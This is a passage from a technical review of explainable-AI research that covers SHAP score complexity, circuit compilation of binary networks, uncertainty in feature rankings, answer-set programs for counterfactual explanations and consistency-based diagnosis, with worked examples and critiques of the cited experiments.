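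At about the same time, Van den Broeck and co-authors proved that, under product distributions and mild conditions, computing SHAP for a class of classifiers is as hard as computing the expected label, up to polynomial factors. Their result implies the main positive result of Arenas and colleagues, whose algorithm is more direct because it doesn't repeatedly call a separate routine for expected labels.

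### Approximation and newer results

When exact SHAP scores are too hard to compute, an approximation may be good enough. Arenas and colleagues studied this for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs. Counting the satisfying inputs of a DNF formula exactly is #P-hard, but a randomized algorithm can approximate the count efficiently. For SHAP scores, unless NP = RP, which most researchers think is false, no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can guarantee a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 3/4, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. This holds even if all entities are equally likely and each AND contains at most two features and no negations.

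The proof for general DNF formulas uses the classifier "φ or x", where φ is a DNF formula and x = 1 in the entity. The score of x is 0 exactly when φ is always true, and an algorithm with bounded relative error must return exactly 0 in that case. Such an algorithm could therefore test whether φ is always true, which is a hard problem.

These theorems concern relative error, which is a demanding standard for scores near zero. Random sampling can still estimate a score to within a fixed margin, such as 0.01, with high probability, because every contribution lies between −1 and 1. Sampling is less reliable for ranking features with similar scores. Arenas and colleagues proved, again under standard assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide which of two features has the lower score, even for DNF formulas without negations.

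Later results depend on which version of SHAP one computes. The version described so far is conditional SHAP, which averages over entities that share the revealed values. Interventional SHAP draws the hidden values independently of the revealed ones, and baseline SHAP takes them from one fixed reference entity. Conditional and interventional SHAP coincide if features are independent. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that conditional SHAP can otherwise be much harder to compute. For a decision tree under the empirical distribution, conditional SHAP is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), while the other two versions take polynomial time. The same gap appears for linear regression and for ensembles of trees that predict a number.

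This helps users of common software, since KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute the interventional version. But for tree ensembles that vote on a class, such as random forests, all three versions are hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues also proved hardness for neural networks, even in highly simplified settings and for baseline SHAP.

### Compiling a neural network into a circuit

A neural network can still be tractable if one can convert it into a suitable circuit. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, did this for a binary network, whose weights and signals are all −1 or 1. The conversion has four steps:

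1. Write each neuron as a logical formula. A neuron switches on when enough of its inputs have the same sign as their weights. With weights −1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0.16, for example, two matching inputs are enough.
2. Substitute these formulas into one another layer by layer, simplifying along the way, until one formula in conjunctive normal form (an AND of ORs) describes the whole network.
3. Compile this formula into a sentential decision diagram, a branching structure that satisfies both circuit conditions.
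4. Rewrite the diagram as a circuit with at most two inputs per gate and run the SHAP algorithm on it.

In the paper's small example, a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons reduces to a rule that returns 1 exactly when at most one input is true.

The experiment used 1990 census data on 20,640 blocks of houses in California. The label was whether a block's median house value was above average. Bertossi and León turned the features into 13 binary inputs, and their network had one hidden layer of 13 neurons. The resulting formula had 2,391 clauses, and the circuit had 18,671 nodes. Producing the formula took 1.3 hours, and the rest of the conversion took less than a second.

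Computing all the scores for 100 blocks took 7.7 hours with the network as a black box and 4.2 minutes with the circuit, which was about 110 times as fast. Including conversion time, the circuit was still more than five times as fast. Both methods gave identical scores, as expected.

However, the black-box method was a weak baseline. Thirteen binary features allow only 8,192 entities, so a complete table of labels has fewer entries than the circuit has nodes. Bertossi and León computed this table in advance but then evaluated the SHAP formula directly for each entity. Reusing partial sums from the table would give all 13 scores for a block in a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations, or well under a second on a computer. The experiment confirms that the circuit method works, but the speed-up comes largely from comparing it with a slow alternative.

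The circuit method should have a real advantage when there are too many features to list all entities in a table. But the conversion may then take too long. Its first two steps take exponential time in the worst case, and the third is exponential in the formula's treewidth, a measure of how interconnected its variables are. According to the paper, the treewidth should be small in general, but in the experiment it was 12, the highest possible value for 13 variables. The network has 182 weights, each with two possible values, while networks in use often have billions of real-valued weights. Bertossi and León leave non-binary networks to future work.

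The scores also depend on an unrealistic population. Five of the 13 features record a block's location, such as inland or near the bay, and exactly one of them should be true. Bertossi and León treated all 8,192 combinations of features as equally likely, although 27 of every 32 describe a block with no location or with several. They acknowledge that the uniform distribution ignores dependencies between features and suggest adding logical constraints to account for them.

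### SHAP under an uncertain population

Even if features are independent, one rarely knows how common each value is. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, treat these unknown probabilities as variables, which turns the SHAP score into a polynomial. Their example classifier has the same rule as the small neural network above. It returns 1 if at most one of the features x, y and z is 1. For the entity (0,0,0), the score of z is

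p_z (3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y) / 6,

where p_x is the probability that x is 1, and likewise for y and z. If z = 1 is common, then learning that z is 0 is informative, because most entities with z = 1 get label 0. If z = 1 is rare, it is less so. The table gives the scores with p_x and p_y both at 1/2. The Resp scores follow from their definition.

| Probability that z = 1 | SHAP of z | SHAP of x and of y | Resp of z | Resp of x and of y |
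|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Changing one probability moves z from first place to last, even though the classifier and the entity stay the same. Resp has the same problem here. Only plain responsibility is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how common values are. It gives all three features 1/2 in both cases.

If we know only a range for each probability, the ranges form a box-shaped region, and a feature's SHAP interval runs from its lowest to its highest score in that region. If p_y is 1, p_x is between 1/3 and 1/2, and p_z is between 1/3 and 2/3, the score of z lies between 5/36 and 8/27, or roughly 0.14 and 0.30. Both extremes occur at corners of the region. The polynomial contains no squares or higher powers, so if we vary one probability and hold the others fixed, the score changes along a straight line and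 is highest at one end of the range. Moving each probability in turn to the end with the higher score leads to a corner, and the same method works for the lowest score.

This leaves finitely many points to check, but with n features there can be 2^n corners. Cifuentes and colleagues proved that deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold within the region is NP-complete even for decision trees, for which a single SHAP score can be computed in polynomial time. It is also NP-complete to decide whether a score can be zero, whether it can be positive at some points in the region and negative at others, or whether one feature can rank below another.

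Their experiment used the same housing data with eight binary features and a decision tree that was 80% accurate. To simulate uncertainty, they estimated each probability from five samples of the data and allowed it to vary by one standard deviation around the median estimate. They computed the scores for 20 randomly chosen blocks at all 256 corners. With samples of 12.8% of the data, the full ranking of features still depended on the distribution for 10 of the 20 blocks. With samples of 6.4%, the top three features changed for 4 of them.

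For one block, median income and closeness to the ocean were always the top two features. Their order reversed at 4 of the 256 corners with samples of 0.4%, but closeness to the ocean was always first with samples of 6.4%. The order of features can be certain even when their intervals overlap. At 0.4%, the interval for house age overlapped with those of three other features, but house age never ranked below them, because the scores move together as the probabilities change.

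The numbers come from one dataset and 20 blocks, and a ranking counts as unstable if it changes at a single corner, however small the change in the scores. On the other hand, the analysis varies only how common each value is and assumes that features are independent. Latitude and longitude are not independent in California, so the intervals leave out part of the uncertainty. Cifuentes and colleagues suggest conditioning on known constraints as a next step.

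### Can exact scores mislead?

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to the score itself. They argued in 2023 that SHAP can mislead about which features matter even if we compute it exactly and know the distribution. The algorithm by Arenas and colleagues contributed to this debate by providing exact scores to compare with the output of the SHAP software.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. An irrelevant feature's value belongs to no such set, and the feature is never part of a minimal change that alters the prediction. They argue that SHAP can give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones.

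*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives an example with two binary features. The model returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns −1/2 for x2 = 0 and 3/2 for x2 = 1. For the input (1,1), x1 guarantees the output regardless of x2, but the SHAP score is 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. The score for x1 is 0 because revealing it first raises the estimate from 3/4 to 1, while revealing it second lowers the estimate from 5/4 to 1, and these two contributions cancel.

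This extreme case can't arise for a classifier with labels 0 and 1. If a value alone guarantees label 1, revealing it never lowers the estimate, so its score is positive. But a milder problem does occur. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the client meets three conditions or has a guarantor, and all combinations are equally likely. A client without a guarantor meets all three conditions and gets the loan. Each condition has a SHAP score of 15/64, and the missing guarantor has a score of −17/64. If we rank features by the absolute value of their scores, as people often do, the missing guarantor comes first, although it is irrelevant to the approval. Its Resp score is 0, and each condition's is 1/2.

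One reply is that the score measures which way a feature leans the classifier. Arenas and colleagues read a high positive score as leaning it towards acceptance and a strongly negative one as leaning it towards rejection. The score of −17/64 is then sensible, because lacking a guarantor does make approval less likely. Marques-Silva and Huang's examples refute another common reading, on which a score of 0 means that the feature contributed nothing. They also show a practical danger, since a client who asks why the bank approved the loan would probably take the highest-ranked feature as the reason.

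*Null importance* (2026) supports the view that the question matters. It points out that the meaning of a zero Shapley score depends entirely on the value function, the quantity being divided among the features. For scores based on a model's risk, it warns against using the Shapley value as a general test of whether a feature adds anything once all the others are available, because the value averages over all sets of features.

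In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) respond to another criticism, that their earlier examples were artificial because they treated class labels as numbers. They present a model with real-valued inputs and outputs that, they argue, has the same flaw. They no longer reject Shapley values for explanation, but blame the use of expected values. They replace the expected label of a set of revealed features with 1 if those features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, so irrelevant features always score 0. In the loan example, each condition gets 1/3 and the missing guarantor gets 0.

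They compared this score with the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten-digit images, and found essentially no correlation between the two feature rankings. The choice of score therefore matters in practice, but the comparison had no independent standard, so it does not show which ranking serves people better.

The new score also removes the dependence on the population that Cifuentes and colleagues studied, because a guarantee does not depend on how common the values are. But a single exception, however rare, counts as much as many exceptions. Guarantees are hard to check for complex models, so the software tests them only against a sample of inputs, and the choice of sample again affects the scores. In April 2026 Létoffé and colleagues still described the standard SHAP score as provably lacking in rigor and presented their version as its correction.

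## Reasoning about counterfactuals with logic programs and diagnosis

SHAP and Resp combine the labels of many counterfactual versions of an entity into one number. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals and Explanations* (2021), Bertossi argues that these versions are also interesting in their own right. A client might want to know whether moving to another address would get her the loan, or whether she can't get it without a higher salary. She can't learn either from a score for her address or salary. In 2023 Bertossi added that current explanation methods generally don't use logical reasoning explicitly. He proposes describing the counterfactual versions in a logic program, which the user can query like a database.

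### Answer-set programming

Bertossi writes these programs in answer-set programming (ASP), where a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Suppose a program contains the fact that the street is wet. By one rule, if the street is wet and the program can't derive that a pipe has burst, then it has rained or someone has cleaned the street. By another, if it has rained, the roofs are wet. This program has two solutions, called answer sets: one with the wet street, the rain and the wet roofs, and one with the wet street and the cleaning. An answer set never contains more than the rules require, so neither has both rain and cleaning. If we add the fact that a pipe has burst, the program no longer concludes that it has rained or that someone has cleaned the street. In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

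Each answer set describes one possible world. In Bertossi's programs, that world is one way of changing an entity until its label changes.

### A program for a small decision tree

Bertossi presented the first of these programs in *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020). In the extended version, *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020), he runs several of them on the DLV solver. One example uses a textbook decision tree for whether to play tennis. The tree returns 1 (play) if the outlook is overcast, sunny with normal humidity, or rainy with a weak wind, and 0 otherwise. The entity to explain is (sunny, normal, weak), which has label 1.

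The program has these parts:

1. Facts list the possible values of each feature and the original entity.
2. Three rules give label 1, one for each way of reaching it in the tree. A fourth gives label 0 to every entity for which the program can't derive label 1. A single line that calls an external Python program can replace all four, so the method also works for a black-box classifier.
3. The intervention rule changes one value for as long as the label is 1. If x, y and z are the current values and x′, y′ and z′ are different ones, it reads: *if (x, y, z) has label 1, then change it to (x′, y, z) or (x, y′, z) or (x, y, z′).* Each "or" opens up alternative answer sets.
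4. The stopping rule marks a changed entity as final once it has label 0.
5. Hard constraints discard any answer set that returns to the original entity. In some versions of the program, they also discard those that never reach label 0.
6. Further rules list the features whose values differ between the original and the final entity, and count them.
7. Weak constraints treat each of these differences as a violation. The solver keeps only the answer sets with the fewest violations.

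Bertossi reports two counterfactual versions when the weak constraints are left out. The first, (sunny, high, weak), changes only the humidity. The second, (rain, normal, strong), changes both the outlook and the wind, and neither change would have been enough alone. The rules also allow (sunny, high, strong) and (rain, high, strong), which the paper does not list. Both change the humidity but also make unnecessary changes.

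The paper scores each feature value with x-Resp, a plain responsibility score based only on minimal sets of changed features, where changing only some of the features in the set could not change the label. Normal humidity therefore scores 1, while the sunny outlook and the weak wind score 1/2 each. With the weak constraints switched on, only (sunny, high, weak) remains, so the program returns only the values with the highest score.

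### Asking questions of the answer sets

*Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) uses a naive Bayes classifier for the same decision, with temperature as a fourth feature. For each label, the classifier multiplies the label's overall frequency by the frequency of each feature value among past days with that label, then picks the label with the larger product. For (rain, high temperature, normal humidity, weak wind), the product is 0.021 for playing and 0.005 for not playing. If the humidity changes to high, the products become 0.011 and 0.018, so the label changes to not playing.

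The user can query the answer sets with a brave query, which returns what is true in at least one of them, or a cautious query, which returns what is true in all of them. A refused client could use a brave query to find out whether she could be approved by changing at most two features, and a cautious query to find out what she would have to change in any case. In the tennis example, a cautious query shows that humidity does not have to change. Every counterfactual version has high humidity except one, in which the outlook is sunny and the wind is strong.

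Bertossi and Reyes also use a brave query to find the responsibility of the outlook. The outlook changes in versions with two, three or four changes, and taking the smallest number gives a score of 1/2. This score is correct, but the method can fail because some versions contain unnecessary changes. Temperature changes only in versions with at least three changes, such as (rain, medium, high, strong), so the same query would give it 1/3. Its correct score is 0, because high is already the least favourable temperature for playing and changing it can never turn a yes into a no. The weak constraints avoid this error, but only by leaving out every score below the highest. To find the lower scores, the program must also check whether each change is necessary, as Bertossi suggests in the 2020 paper.

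### Adding knowledge of the domain

Some counterfactual versions make no sense or are useless to the person concerned. An applicant can't become younger, and a six-year-old can't be married. In a logic program, one added line can exclude such cases, whereas a conventional program might need substantial changes. Alternatively, the intervention rule can allow age only to rise, and the explanation may then amount to telling the applicant to wait. John is 18 and would get the loan at 25, but Bertossi notes that a seven-year wait may not be feasible, while a slightly higher salary might be. Another rule can mark the versions that the applicant could bring about as actionable.

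Constraints also affect the scores. Bertossi considers a region where rain and strong wind never occur together. Excluding this combination from the decision-tree program removes the counterfactual version (rain, normal, strong), the only one that gave the outlook and the wind scores above 0. Their x-Resp scores fall from 1/2 to 0, although the classifier and the entity have not changed.

Changing one value at a time causes problems when features depend on each other. Software often divides a number into ranges and gives each range its own yes-or-no feature, exactly one of which should be true. Moving to another range then takes two changes, and the entity in between belongs to two ranges or to none. If this impossible entity gets label 0, the program stops there and may never reach the valid entity with both changes. To avoid this, the intervention rule would have to make both changes in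 one step.

### Causes of an output and causes in the world

Except where such rules apply, the programs change each feature as if the others would stay the same. This is reasonable for explaining why the classifier returned its label, because the label depends only on the values the classifier receives. It is a problem if the applicant wants to act on the explanation, because changing one thing in the world often changes others. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera raised this objection in their 2021 work on algorithmic recourse, arguing that advice should be based on causal knowledge of what a person's actions would bring about.

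Dasgupta (2025), in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, gives the example of an applicant whose credit score is too low for a loan. The smallest counterfactual change is to raise the credit score, so the score would have responsibility 1. But the applicant can't raise it directly. He has to pay off his debts, which raises his score to 620, enough for the loan.

A constraint solves only part of this problem. Suppose we forbid a high credit score for anyone in debt. The smallest permitted change then alters both debt and credit score, so each has responsibility 1/2. The result is realistic, but the program counts two changes when the applicant needs to do only one thing, and its output doesn't show which change leads to the other.

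Rules can express such consequences. Bertossi and Reyes sketch a program for a region where temperature determines humidity, so changing the temperature also changes the humidity. Their stopping rule applies only to entities that result directly from an intervention, and would have to be extended to entities whose humidity has then been adjusted.

Dasgupta's system, CoGS, focuses on these consequences. It takes as input decision rules that lead to the unwanted outcome and causal rules that link features. A learning algorithm can generate both from data, and a user approves the causal ones. CoGS then searches for a path to a state that satisfies the causal rules and avoids the unwanted outcome. The output is this path rather than a responsibility score, and each step is either a direct action, such as paying off debt, or a causal effect, such as the rise in the credit score.

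How reliable a CoGS plan is depends on the rules it uses. In an example from census data, the goal is an income above $50,000 a year. The plan has an unmarried man become a husband, and a causal rule updates his marital status to match. That rule is true by definition, but the link between being a husband and earning more is a pattern in the data, which doesn't show that marrying would raise his income. His capital gain also increases from $6,000 to more than $6,849, though the published path lists no action for this.

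Dasgupta defines "P causes Q" as "if P then Q, and if not P then not Q". This definition is symmetric, so it also makes Q a cause of P. The direction has to come from elsewhere, such as a decision about which features a person can change directly. In his 2026 paper, Bertossi likewise notes that a purely logical model does not separate causes from effects. To separate them, he recommends structural models, in which arrows and equations specify which variables determine which.

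### Scale and probabilities

CoGS took between 1.1 and 3.2 seconds to find a path in three examples with four to seven features, and Dasgupta lists its high computing time as a limitation. Bertossi's worked examples have only three or four features. He proved that deciding whether an x-Resp score exceeds a threshold can be NP-complete, even if the classifier runs in polynomial time. His theorem measures the input by the size of the entity plus the size of the population. If the population means all possible entities, one could check each of them in polynomial time, so the result makes sense only as the number of features grows. ASP is suited to problems of this difficulty, but large cases can still be slow. Bertossi calls his specification "ideal" because it considers every combination of values, and he suggests limiting the number of changes or using only entities from a sample.

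When a feature has many values, x-Resp ignores how many of the alternatives change the label. This problem led to the Resp score, which needs expected values that ordinary ASP systems handle poorly. Even the naive Bayes program has to represent probabilities as whole percentages, such as 22 for 2/9. Bertossi hopes that probabilistic versions of ASP will help.

He also shows how to build a constraint into the population itself. If P is the original distribution and C is the set of entities that satisfy the constraint, the new probability of a set of entities A is

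P(A and C) / P(C).

Entities that break the constraint then have probability zero, and the others keep their relative frequencies. SHAP or Resp can use this distribution directly. Bertossi suggests comparing this approach experimentally with one that restricts the interventions, but does not do so himself.

### Diagnosis as a search for causes

Consistency-based diagnosis, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1987, is an older method for explaining faults. Suppose a circuit feeds inputs a and b into an AND gate, then feeds the result and a third input c into an OR gate. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the output should be 1, but we observe 0. This contradicts the assumption that both gates work normally. Assuming that the OR gate is abnormal removes the contradiction. Assuming only that the AND gate is abnormal doesn't, because a normal OR gate outputs 1 whenever c = 1. A diagnosis is a set of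 components that we can assume to be abnormal, with all others normal, to make the model consistent with the observation.

Bertossi's 2026 paper treats these assumptions as counterfactual interventions. He extends the definitions of cause and responsibility from tuples to components. A component is a cause if the contradiction remains when the contingency set is assumed abnormal, but disappears when the component is assumed abnormal too. The OR gate therefore has responsibility 1 and the AND gate has responsibility 0.

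By Proposition 1 in the paper, a component is a counterfactual cause exactly when it forms a diagnosis by itself. It is an actual cause with minimal contingency set Γ exactly when it and Γ together form a minimal diagnosis. The earlier result on database repairs has the same form, with minimal deletion sets in place of minimal diagnoses.

Bertossi then applies diagnosis to a classifier, the circuit

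x1 and (x2 or (not x2 and x3 and x4)).

For the input (1,0,1,0), the classifier returns 0. To explain this, Bertossi supposes that the output should have been 1 and that the gates work, so the fault must be in the inputs. An "abnormal" input takes the opposite value. Changing x2 to 1 makes the output 1, so x2 is a diagnosis by itself. So is x4, since x3 is already 1. The values of x2 and x4 each have responsibility 1. Changing x1 or x3 to 0 can never turn the output from 0 to 1, whatever the other inputs are, so their values have responsibility 0.

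Proposition 1 assumes a model that describes only how normal components behave. In such a model, adding components to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis. This property fails in the classifier model, which also specifies what abnormal inputs do. In the example, x2 is a diagnosis, but x1 and x2 together are not.

The proposition can then fail too. The classifier "x1 and (not x2 or x3)" returns 0 for (0,0,0), and the only minimal diagnosis is x1. But changing both x1 and x2 leaves the output at 0, and then changing x3 makes it 1. By the paper's definition, x3 is an actual cause with responsibility 1/3, although it belongs to no minimal diagnosis. Under the 2020 definition of x-Resp, which counts only minimal sets of changes, x3 would have responsibility 0. The two definitions agree for database queries like those in Bertossi's examples, because deleting more tuples can never make such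 a query true again.

Kernel diagnoses, which Bertossi mentions as a topic for future work, may help here. They specify which components must be normal as well as which must be abnormal. The last example has two kernel diagnoses. In the first, x1 is abnormal and x2 is normal. In the second, x1 and x3 are both abnormal.

Bertossi suggests that diagnosis and explainable AI can borrow from each other. Diagnosis could use a score from explainable AI to rank suspect components and to find the most relevant diagnoses first. In return, explainable AI could use established algorithms for finding diagnoses, some of which have already helped Bertossi and Salimi in their work on causes in databases. The paper develops these connections mainly through examples and only for yes-or-no variables. Bertossi writes that the work has "barely started to scratch the surface".

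### Explainable AI as part of AI

The link to diagnosis fits Bertossi's wider view that new explanation methods build on older AI research, or can be seen as doing so. The abstract of his March 2023 talk, Carleton University's *Explainable AI for Classification and Decision Systems* (2023), describes explainable AI as "at the very core of AI" rather than a kind of meta-analysis of AI methods.

In his overview of the same year, Bertossi similarly argues that ethical AI, in which he includes explainability, fairness, bias and trust, is part of AI, though some people regard it as only being about AI. He says that a system able to explain itself is still an AI system, and that AI researchers do the technical work of modelling and implementing explanations. He adds that finding explanations is an intelligent activity, which makes it a natural subject for AI, and that systems can learn from explanations.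 He accepts that many people in the area do no AI research, but does not think this places the area outside AI.

His comments on regulation in these papers are brief. In 2021, he and Reyes wrote that explanations can only become more relevant, partly because of new laws on explainability, transparency and fairness. In 2023, he noted that some countries already require guarantees of ethical behaviour from AI systems that affect users. He does not discuss what such laws should require in either passage.
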